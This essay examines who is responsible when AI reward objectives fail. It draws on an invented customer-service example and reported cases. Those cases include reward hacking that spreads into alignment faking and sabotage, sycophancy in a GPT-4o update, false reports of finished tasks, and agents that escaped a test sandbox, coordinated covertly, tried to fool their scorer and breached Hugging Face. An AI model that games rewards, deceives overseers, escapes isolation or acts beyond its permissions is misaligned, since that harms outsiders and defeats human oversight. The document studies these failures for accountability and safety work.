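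Trusilo and Danks (2024) apply a similar standard in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* to developers whose civilian systems end up in armed conflict. They hold developers responsible for uses that were reasonably foreseeable, whether or not anyone foresaw them. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. By contrast, they imagine a machine that kills a random person whenever one particular individual takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If that individual has never heard of the machine, they are not to blame for the deaths.

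Most rewards fall between the rock and the breathing, and Trusilo and Danks do not define "reasonable" precisely. This leaves room for hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who knew how an episode turned out rated that outcome as having been more likely than people who did not know. Investigators who have read the refund messages will find the trick obvious. To guard against this, they can show the reward function to several engineers who have not heard the story, give them only the information available before training, and ask how the reward might fail. If most of them mention keeping customers quiet without helping, the criticism does not depend on hindsight. If hardly any do, the claim that the engineer should have known is weak. The test is still a little unfair to her, since she may never have had anyone ask her how the reward might fail.

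A harder problem is that critics can make any failure seem foreseeable by describing it broadly enough after the event. To say that a team should have known about a failure, they must describe it narrowly enough to tell the team what to test. "The assistant may behave badly" is too vague, but a team can check whether customers stop writing while their problems remain unsolved. There must also have been evidence at the time that systems of this sort fail in this way.

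A team that foresees a kind of failure has a duty to take precautions, but if it takes them, it may not be to blame when one such failure still happens. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a care home with a robot that helps residents to stand. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders. Excessive force is an obvious hazard for such a machine, so its developers had a duty to limit and test the force it could use. But they had worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make it safe, and Porter suggests that they were arguably not negligent in failing to foresee the harm. That seems right if they took sensible precautions against excessive force.

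### What engineers can now be expected to know

Evidence that programs exploit flawed rewards has been public for years. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs by selecting those with the best scores. In one, a program had to produce output that matched a file of correct answers. The winning version deleted the file and produced nothing, which counted as a match. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of such cases since 2018, and DeepMind's 2020 post on the subject reported around 60.

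These catalogues show that many kinds of system game their objectives, but they don't show how often, because people submit striking failures and not ordinary successes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem more systematically. They built four simulated settings with misspecified rewards, including traffic control and pandemic response, and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing model size or training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward.

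In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars, and one proxy rewarded it for high average speed, although the researchers wanted short journeys. Larger models learned to stop a car on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic moving quickly but left the cars behind it waiting. In some cases, true performance fell sharply once the agents passed a certain level of capability. An engineer who tests a small model and finds no problem therefore has weak grounds for trusting a larger one trained on the same reward.

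In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research found that the damage can spread beyond the task. They taught a language model about several ways of cheating on programming tests, either through extra training documents or through hints in its instructions. One trick was to end the test program early with the signal that normally means success. They then chose real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were open to such cheating, and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning.

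The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked about its goals, in about half of its responses it reasoned about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the cheating continued.

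The researchers supplied the tricks and picked vulnerable tasks, so these percentages do not show how often ordinary training goes wrong. But the result changes what a team can foresee. In 2022, a team that trained a coding model on exploitable tests could foresee that the model would cheat on them, but could hardly foresee that it would go on to sabotage research. The sabotage surprised the researchers themselves three years later. A team that does the same now can foresee both. The example also helps answer the complaint that every failure counts as foreseeable, because this kind of failure was not reasonably foreseeable until someone had found it.

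Engineers also cannot assume that newer models no longer have this problem. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated.

### Testing one reward

The electricity company's engineer could have begun by listing hazards with the staff who already answer customers. People stop writing when their problem is solved, but also when they give up, phone instead, or believe a false promise. Customers who find writing difficult may give up sooner, so the reward would overstate how well the assistant serves them. The most serious case might be a household that depends on powered medical equipment and is about to be disconnected. Such households are too rare for an average score to show what happened to them, so they need their own tests.

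The team then needs to compare silence with an independent measure of whether customers got help. Staff could draw 200 past conversations at random, look up the accounts, phone the customers and record whether each problem was solved, without knowing whether the customer had written again. They should check the outcome at least two weeks after the conversation, since a customer may still believe a false promise after seven days. If silence is a poor sign of a solved problem even when human staff write the replies, the team can drop the reward before training anything. The team has to keep the independent measure out of training, because rewarding the assistant for it would turn it into another proxy.

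The team can search for exploits by asking what behavior would earn the most points for the least help. An assistant that never replies is a good first test, because it would score well if enough customers gave up. Someone who did not design the reward can also play the assistant and try to score without solving any customer's problem. A determined tester would soon notice the seven-day limit and promise customers something on day ten, after the limit has passed. The team can also train a trial copy on simulated customers and check which exploits it learns.

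The next step is to raise the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training or selection pushes up the score. The team can train for longer, or have the assistant draft several replies and send the one with the highest predicted reward, moving from 4 drafts to 16 and then 64. Each stage can start with past cases and simulated customers, then move to a few real customers who have agreed to take part, with staff ready to step in.

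Suppose that over three stages the share of customers who stay silent rises from 70 to 80 to 92 per cent, while the share whose problems are solved goes from 66 to 69 to 55 per cent. An engineer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. If the team checked 200 conversations per stage, each figure for solved problems has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points, so the rise from 66 to 69 could easily be due to chance. The fall to 55 is unlikely to be, and the team should stop at that stage and repair the reward. Because Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes, good results at low pressure do not justify skipping stages, and the last stage should apply at least as much pressure as the released system will face.

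Finally, someone has to read the transcripts. Anyone who watched OpenAI's racing boat for a minute would have seen that it was circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. The team should read a random sample, the highest-scoring conversations, and those in which the customer stopped replying before the problem was solved. The refund trick would be easy to spot in the last group.

### How little 300 clean runs prove

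Suppose the team repairs the reward and then runs the assistant 300 times without a false promise. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a clean test would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. Statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, and it is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

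At 100,000 conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 per cent means about 1,000 false promises a day. The real number may be zero, but the test cannot show that. About 74 per cent of the time, a 300-run test would miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, and that failure would then affect about 100 customers a day. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the team would need about 300,000 runs without a failure.

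Whether a 1 per cent bound is good enough depends on the harm. It might be enough for mistakes about office opening hours, but not for wrongful disconnections. When a failure is rare and serious, a team usually cannot run enough tests to rule it out and has to block it by other means. For example, the company could use ordinary software to stop any message that promises a refund unless the accounts system has recorded one.

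If one run in the 300 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 per cent. Fixing that case produces a different system, so engineers can't count the other 299 runs as passes for the repaired assistant. They have to start the count again, preferably with new cases. If they keep repairing and retesting on the same 300, they will end up with an assistant that handles those cases well but may still fail on others.

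The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 questions asked ten times each, and the assistant treats a repeated question the same way every time. The team then has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 9.5 per cent, or 9,500 failures a day. An overall figure can also hide a higher failure rate in one group. If only 15 of 300 independent runs involved customers writing in a second language, seeing no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent among those customers.

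Real use also changes as energy prices rise, winter brings different complaints, and the company updates the model. Some people will search for a message that makes the assistant grant a refund they are not owed, and random test questions are a poor measure of how often they will succeed. A capable model may also detect that a conversation is a test and behave better in it than with customers. More test runs of the same sort would not solve any of these problems.

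### Testing on people who have not agreed to it

Some risks become visible only in use. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to assess its benefits and risks straightforwardly. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental in this sense. Introducing an experimental technology amounts to a social experiment, even if no one calls it one. He connects this with a dilemma that David Collingridge described. Early on, people can still change a technology but do not know its effects, and by the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change.

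Medical researchers normally need the informed consent of their subjects. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger's textbook *Ethics in Engineering* proposed the same requirement for engineers. Van de Poel objects that developers often cannot identify everyone a technology will affect, and that requiring each person's consent would let any one of them block it, however much it benefits others. When developers cannot readily identify the people affected, Martin and Schinzinger would accept consent from a group that represents them, provided that the information a rational person would need is widely available. But if the group must be unanimous, any member can still block the technology, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether this is still informed consent. For a new technology, the necessary information may not even exist yet.

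Van de Poel instead derives sixteen conditions from the broader principles behind the rules for medical experiments. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, lists the conditions and the principles they serve. The table shortens the conditions and puts each under one principle, though several serve two.

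| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; the experimenters monitor data and risks while protecting privacy; they can and will adapt or stop the experiment; they contain risks as far as reasonably possible; they scale up deliberately; they keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in; they do not undermine resilience |
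| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits; responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment are clear |
| Respect for autonomy | Subjects are informed; democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment; subjects can influence it; subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | Vulnerable subjects are left out, get extra protection or particularly benefit; hazards and benefits are fairly distributed; harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated |

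The electricity company could meet most of these conditions. It could start with a few hundred customers, tell them about the assistant, and let anyone switch to a human. It could exclude households that depend on medical equipment, repay anyone the assistant misled, and keep enough staff that it could switch the assistant off. Approval by a democratically legitimate body would be harder to get, although an energy regulator might provide it.

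How strict a team's precautions should be can depend on how much the system does by itself. Dekker and colleagues, who write about AI in schools, recommend gradual testing when the teacher stays in control, and would require it when the teacher sometimes hands oversight to the system. By the same reasoning, an assistant that drafts replies for staff to check needs less strict precautions than one that sends replies itself.

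Consent itself is not among the sixteen conditions, so an experiment can in principle satisfy them without it. The company's customers at least know about the assistant and can avoid it. A pedestrian can avoid an experimental self-driving car only by staying off the streets, and the company Hugging Face had no choice when OpenAI's agents broke into it during a test in July 2026. Nobody could test a self-driving car on a public road if every condition were strictly necessary, but if developers may trade the conditions against each other, they will be tempted to let large expected benefits make up for the pedestrian's lack of choice.

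A reasonable compromise is to make the other conditions stricter when people have less choice. For the car, this could mean low speeds, a few streets at first, approval by a council that residents can vote out, and compensation that victims do not have to fight for. People who regard consent as a right that no benefit can outweigh will still object, because the pedestrian has not been asked. Van de Poel would answer that such a right lets any one person stop a technology that might benefit everyone else.

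## Dividing the work so that someone answers for the objective

One engineer wrote the electricity company's reward, so everyone knew whom to ask about it. In larger projects, several teams and firms usually supply parts of the objective. Suppose the company replaces its reward with one built this way. Contract workers at a labelling firm read pairs of replies and mark the better one. The firm uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer. Another supplier builds a training environment, a simulation in which the assistant practises on invented customers. The product team keeps its old metric, which counts a reply as successful if the customer doesn't write again within seven days. An engineer then combines the scores, giving 60 per cent of the weight to the reward model and 40 per cent to the metric.

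A false promise of a refund sounds helpful, so the reward model scores it 0.8 out of 1. The customer stays silent, which scores 1, and the total is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88. An honest reply that the refund will take three weeks scores 0.6 with the reward model and 0 for silence, because the customer writes back to complain. Its total is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, so the assistant learns to make false promises.

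Everyone involved can truthfully say that their part worked. The contract workers followed their instructions to pick the reply that read better, and they could not see customers' accounts. The reward model accurately predicted their choices. The simulated customers believed promises, as most real customers do, and the product team measured silence correctly. The engineer combined parts that other people had approved.

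### Four barriers to accountability

*Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, describes four barriers that keep people from answering for the harm computer systems do: many hands, "bugs" that people treat as inevitable, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, applies these barriers to machine learning.

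The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a little to a harm. Nissenbaum observed that the people whose actions lead most directly to a harm are often not the ones who made the decisions. Machine learning involves even more people, because teams build on models that other companies have trained. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent's behaviour depends on both the provider that trained the model and the owner who writes its instructions and sets its permissions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break such agents, and in several cases an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished. If a false report like this hurt somebody, the provider could blame the owner's settings, and the owner could blame the provider's training.

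Researchers disagree about how far a failure can be traced to one part. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares a trained model to a blended soup, because different ingredients could have produced the same behaviour and nobody can recover them from the result. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing a hard but solvable technical problem. Both can be right, because a team that has kept the ingredients can retrain the model without one and see what changes.

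Even then, the team can misread the results. If it removes the silence metric, the false promise still outscores the honest reply, 0.8 to 0.6. If it removes the reward model instead, the false promise wins 1 to 0. Because the problem remains in both cases, a careless investigator might conclude that neither part is at fault, although each is enough to cause it. The team needs to test each part alone as well as the full system without it.

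"Bugs" become a barrier to accountability when programmers treat errors as a natural hazard that is nobody's fault. This excuse is more plausible in machine learning because statistical systems always make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can say that they always expected six errors in every hundred cases, but people decided that this error rate was acceptable and that the system was ready for use. An engineer might likewise say that models always game their rewards, but that is a reason to look for exploits. Once engineers have a good tool for finding an error, it no longer seems inevitable, and leaving it in place starts to look negligent.

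People blame the computer when they say that "the model decided to lie". Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which is a cause of the death but has no intentions. People can also blame mathematics. When critics found bias in Northpointe's risk-assessment tool, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. Even where that is true, somebody has to choose which definition a tool will satisfy. Cooper and colleagues note that developers can alternate between excuses. They can attribute a missed tumour to the expected error rate, call it a bug if a critic rejects that explanation, and return to the error rate if the critic rejects that too.

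Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong property rights in their software but avoid responsibility for what it does. The labelling firm might treat its instructions to workers as a trade secret and use a contract that makes the electricity company liable for bad results. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business that uses AI may not know about risks its suppliers created. The suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not know about the risk, or the risk may arise only when parts from different suppliers interact. A buyer can deal with confidentiality by making disclosure a condition of purchase, but suppliers cannot disclose what they do not know, so the buyer also has to test the assembled system.

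### Where practitioners place responsibility

Interviews suggest that many people who build AI systems think preventing harm is mainly someone else's job. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, spoke to six people at five companies, ranging from a small healthcare software firm to a multinational vehicle maker. All six said that considering ethics was useful to their organisation but that their AI development practices did not take it into account. Five worried that their systems could cause harm, and most of those five could name a precaution. But they thought that once they had taken reasonable measures, staying safe was up to the user.

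A doctor does have a duty to think before following a computer's suggestion. But the same developers believed that users would gain little from technical details. One described paper mill workers who "don't really know what happens inside the system" and, in his company's view, did not need to. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that these developers expected users to judge the system's suggestions critically without understanding how it worked. It is unfair to give users that responsibility without the information they need to carry it out.

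The study had six respondents, so it shows that this attitude exists but not how common it is. It also contains exceptions. The person working on healthcare software felt directly responsible for some users' well-being, and four of the five companies had taken steps to record who made which decisions.

In a 2020 study, Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia and found a more mixed attitude. The practitioners accepted some responsibility but considered it limited. They saw themselves as standing between the powerful bodies that set the terms of their work, the people who used the products, and AI systems that kept developing beyond their control.

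*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) links such attitudes to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand all of them. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people from companies, universities and open source projects, and found that almost everyone acknowledged possible harms but thought preventing them was someone else's job. One person who made general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipes for gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demonstrations expected the next engineer to deal with bias, and thought the client was ultimately responsible. A technical lead whose company sold virtual reality software to the defence industry worked much closer to the customer, but he was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

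This is partly a reasonable response to how little each person can see. *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) explains that modular work splits up the knowledge that ethical judgement requires. A person who receives a dataset may not know how others collected it, and a person who publishes a model may not know how others will use it. Under the knowledge condition, ignorance may excuse each of them, but it is less likely to excuse the managers who divided the work without arranging for anyone to put the knowledge back together.

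Some participants also had more influence than the pipe-maker's comparison implies. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face-detection program into one that recognises whose face it is. Others could still build such a program, but with more effort. One engineer inspected the videos for a project that the client called "object tracking" and saw garment workers who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised the system would flag them for taking breaks. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. She may have been the only person who looked at the videos, and colleagues who had not seen them had less reason to object.

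Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts and participants' referrals, and 26 of the 27 participants were men, so their results do not show what share of engineers hold these views. All three studies also rely mostly on what people said about their work, and an engineer who talks like the pipe-maker may still fix a dangerous fault she finds.

Recent work has repeated these findings more than it has tested them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Widder and Nafus for the claim that people take responsibility only for the parts they directly control, but does not test it again. *No One to Blame* (2026) sets out nine conditions under which nobody is answerable for an AI system, including when several roles or teams within an organisation share responsibility. *Understanding the building blocks of accountability in software engineering* (2024) offers some indirect support.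 It distinguishes the accountability that companies create through rewards and penalties from the kind that develops among colleagues who want to keep their reputation in the team. Widder and Nafus similarly found that concern for reputation, customers and friends led engineers to think about harm outside their own module.

### A responsibility table for one project

Widder and Nafus suggest three changes. Teams can keep the division of labour and specify who does which ethical task, firms can exchange more information with their suppliers and customers, or developers can give up modular work and build each system together with the people it will affect. The last option is demanding. In one of their examples, a team met weekly with community health workers for 19 months, then held further meetings for another six, to create a patient intake form.

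The electricity company could take the first two options by filling in a table before training starts. Each row would list a person and a deputy.

| Who | Task | Must know | Must pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service | Chooses the objective and signs it | What customers need; what each part of the reward measures and omits | The objective in writing, and the harms to avoid, to everyone else |
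| Lead at the labelling firm | Instructs the workers and trains the reward model | What the workers can and cannot see | The instructions, how often workers disagreed, and which replies they could not judge, to the reward engineer |
| Environment builder at the second supplier | Builds the simulated customers and accounts | How real customers and accounts behave | Known differences from real use, known exploits and every later change, to the reward engineer and the tester |
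| Reward engineer | Combines the parts and sets the weights | How each part can mislead | The formula, and the reason for each change, to the tester |
| Tester | Looks for exploits and checks whether customers got help | The whole reward and the conditions of real use | All results, and what remains untested, to the safety director |
| Safety director | May stop training or release | The test results and any unresolved objections | The decision and the reasons for it, to everyone else |

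The tester and the safety director should not report to the head of customer service, who wants the assistant released. *What's my role?* (2024), which proposes a way to model responsibilities for safety-critical AI, cites the political theorist Dennis Thompson's advice to give conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. Empty cells also help the company find problems before customers do, such as when nobody can say who may stop the release.

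The table would have helped the company catch the false promises by making someone responsible for passing on information that already existed. It requires the lead at the labelling firm to report which replies the workers could not judge, including every promise about an account they could not see. The reward engineer would then know that a score of 0.8 for a refund message means little. She could let the workers see the account records, and the tester could compare promises with actual refunds.

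The people in the table could still miss a different failure. Suppose the assistant learns to tell customers with complicated problems to phone the company. The tester approves, because phone staff solve nearly all such problems. Meanwhile, the manager of the phone line sees fewer routine calls and cuts the evening shift. Customers with the hardest problems now wait for an hour and hang up. Everyone in the table has passed on what they knew, but the harm comes from the assistant's advice combined with a staffing decision by someone outside the table. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the general point that joining components can produce effects that none of them has alone. To notice this failure, someone has to follow customers until their problems are solved, whichever department is dealing with them.

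Widder and Nafus also warn that a clearer division of labour relieves developers of the need to think about anything outside their own task. An engineer could concern herself only with her own row. The company can reduce this risk by letting anyone take a worry about any part of the system to the safety director, and by making the person who signed the objective responsible for any problem that no row covers.

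### Reward Reports

The table becomes outdated when someone changes the reward or leaves the company. In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports to track such changes. A Reward Report describes what a learning system optimises for and why, and its owners update it for as long as the system is in use.

The template's six parts cover, in order, who owns the system and how to contact them, the purpose of the optimisation, the institutions and people the system affects, the technical implementation, the evaluation, and maintenance. The part on purpose lists known ways the system might fail. It also separates performance metrics, which the system is supposed to improve, from oversight metrics, which the team watches without optimising them. For the electricity company, silence and the reward model's score would be performance metrics, and the share of problems solved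 would be an oversight metric.

In the maintenance section, the team states how often it will review the report and which events require an earlier update. The company might review it every three months, and whenever the share of solved problems falls by five percentage points or a supplier changes the reward model. The team also keeps a change log of what it altered and why. For example, it might write that the engineer cut the weight on silence from 40 to 10 per cent because customers were going silent after false promises. An outsider can use such entries to apply the distinction Knox and colleagues draw between good and bad reasons for changing a reward.

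Evidence of the template's use is limited. Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, a film recommender and a traffic control project. These examples show that the template suits very different systems, but not that a company's engineers would keep a report up to date or that doing so would lead to better objectives.

Many companies ask teams to fill in model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits. Widder and Nafus found that engineers saw this as low-status paperwork and that some teams gave it to contractors. A contractor who did not choose the reward can describe its formula but not explain why it was chosen. The person who signed the objective should therefore write the section explaining its purpose, and the safety director can refuse to approve a release until that section is done.

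### Whether the firm itself can be responsible

When many people have contributed to a harm, it is natural to blame the company. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can itself be to blame or whether blaming it is just a convenient way of blaming the people in it.

Philip Pettit argues that a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose three managers at the electricity company must decide whether to release the assistant. The company's rules allow release only if the reward is sound, the tests were adequate and staff can switch the assistant off quickly. Each manager believes that a different condition has not been met and accepts the other two. They vote on the conditions one at a time, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the company releases the assistant. A direct vote on release would have failed by three to nothing, because each manager believes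 that one condition has not been met.

The decision to release therefore does not match any manager's own judgement. It came from the company's procedure, which the company can examine and change. Pettit holds that a firm is fit to be held responsible if it can form judgements in this way, understand reasons and act on them. If we blamed only individuals, each might have a fair excuse, leaving nobody to answer for a harm the firm could have prevented. Blaming the firm also gives it a reason to improve its procedures, which may outlast everyone who works there.

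Manuel Velasquez takes the opposing view in "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do". He argues that people are morally responsible for what they bring about through their own intentions and bodily movements. A corporation has no body, and all its acts are really acts of its members. In the assistant's case, someone designed the voting procedure, three people voted, and someone else switched the assistant on. Velasquez also worries that when we blame the firm, a fine falls on shareholders and employees who may have had nothing to do with the decision, while the people who made the decision can hide behind the company's name.

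Velasquez is right that the firm can do nothing unless people act, but their individual faults may not account for everything that went wrong. If the managers voted by secret ballot, none of them could know that the other two also opposed release. Each had honestly reported a doubt and lost the vote. The person who designed the procedure may have followed normal practice at the time and left years ago. The fault lies mainly in how the company makes decisions, so it is reasonable to demand that the company answer for it and change.

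This does not excuse the members in general. If the managers voted openly, each could see that all three had a reason to refuse, and any of them could have said so before the release. Thompson, who named the problem of many hands, likewise argued that officials remain personally responsible for what they contribute to a collective decision. Blaming the firm does not reduce the responsibility of the manager who kept quiet, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided.

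Each person's responsibility depends on what they did and what they could have done. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes four considerations for sharing responsibility between companies: contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm. They also work for individuals. The contract worker who preferred the friendlier reply contributed to the false promises, but could not see the accounts and had no say over the reward. The engineer who set the weights had more control, and could have asked what the workers could see. The head of customer service signed the objective and had the authority to require an answer.

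## Deciding to release, and what is owed when the system does harm

A safety director who can stop a release still has to decide what evidence would justify stopping it. The decision is hardest when the system tests well but people who know it have doubts. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 and later published an account of how it decided.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this made its answers worse. OpenAI reported a few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them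 to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

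An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.4, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings carry 20 per cent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.50. If they carry 50 per cent, the flattering answer does, at 0.65 to 0.60. The order reverses at about 43 per cent, so a team could raise the weight several times without any visible harm, and then one more small increase could make the system favour the flattering answer.

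In OpenAI's review, the offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared questions, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of them and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it.

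The company released the update because the trial users had responded well, and it later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it reduced the problem by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### When the numbers look good and the testers are uneasy

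The evidence for release was weaker than it looked, because the A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings among its measures and training had pushed the model to earn them. A model that had learned to flatter users would therefore pass the test by doing so. The testers' impressions were a more independent check because they were not part of the reward.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of flawed updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would be uneasy about 6 flawed ones and 18 sound ones, so an update that makes them uneasy has a 25 per cent chance of being flawed, compared with 10 per cent for updates overall. A good A/B result would normally lower that chance. But if the flaw is flattery, flawed updates pass the A/B test at least as often as sound ones, and the chance stays at 25 per cent or higher.

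There is a reasonable case for releasing anyway. Only a few people test a model, and those used to the old version may find any change of tone odd. The model is for its users, who had said they liked it. If a vague feeling could block a release, hardly anything would be released, and these testers had not identified the fault.

This is a good argument against cancelling an update because of a feeling, but the team could also have delayed it. The previous version worked, so a week's delay would have done little harm, while a mistake would reach hundreds of millions of people. In that week, the team could ask each uneasy tester for the conversations that caused the unease, look for what they had in common, and design a test for it. To test for sycophancy, it could ask the model each question twice, once neutrally and once as a user who states a wrong opinion, and count how often the model changes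 its answer to agree. If the new version does this much more often than the old one, the team can weigh that difference against the A/B result. If the team finds nothing after a proper search, it can release the update and record why it overruled the testers.

OpenAI afterwards said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some models before release, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It did not say how serious qualitative concerns would have to be to block a launch.

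There is some evidence that OpenAI now blocks releases over behaviour. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quoting the Wall Street Journal. In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it more often went ahead without asking the user's permission. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the test results were good and only the testers objected.

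### The breach of Hugging Face

A system can also harm outsiders before its makers release it. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off safeguards it uses in its products. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got around this isolation. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

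Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had been trying to do. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that could not be done as intended. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

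The agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they tried to learn how it worked in order to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from this effort and less from a search for answer keys. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives more weight to the search for solutions, but adds that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained. The attack therefore did not improve the agents' scores.

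Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, so their figures for what motivated the agents are estimates. The flaw in the objective is easier to establish. An agent could succeed only by producing an answer, and the score gave it no credit for reporting that a task was impossible. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded similar cheating, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

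OpenAI had several chances to notice before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Its incident leaders still did not grasp the significance in early July |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were communicating through a shared service | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
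| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of that service | It shut the service down, rebuilt it with tighter controls and resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It did not detect the breach |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents | It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |
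| 25 July | The investigation continued | It stopped all training and use of the research model |

The on-call staff have a partial excuse for 27 June. Agents in ExploitGym are told to break into software, so an alert about suspicious activity may have looked like the test working as planned. But the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Once responders knew that the agents were communicating, they knew that one of the controls protecting outsiders had failed. Stopping the run then would have delayed one evaluation. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board that the responders had already found. A responsibility table is meant to prevent such failures to pass on information.

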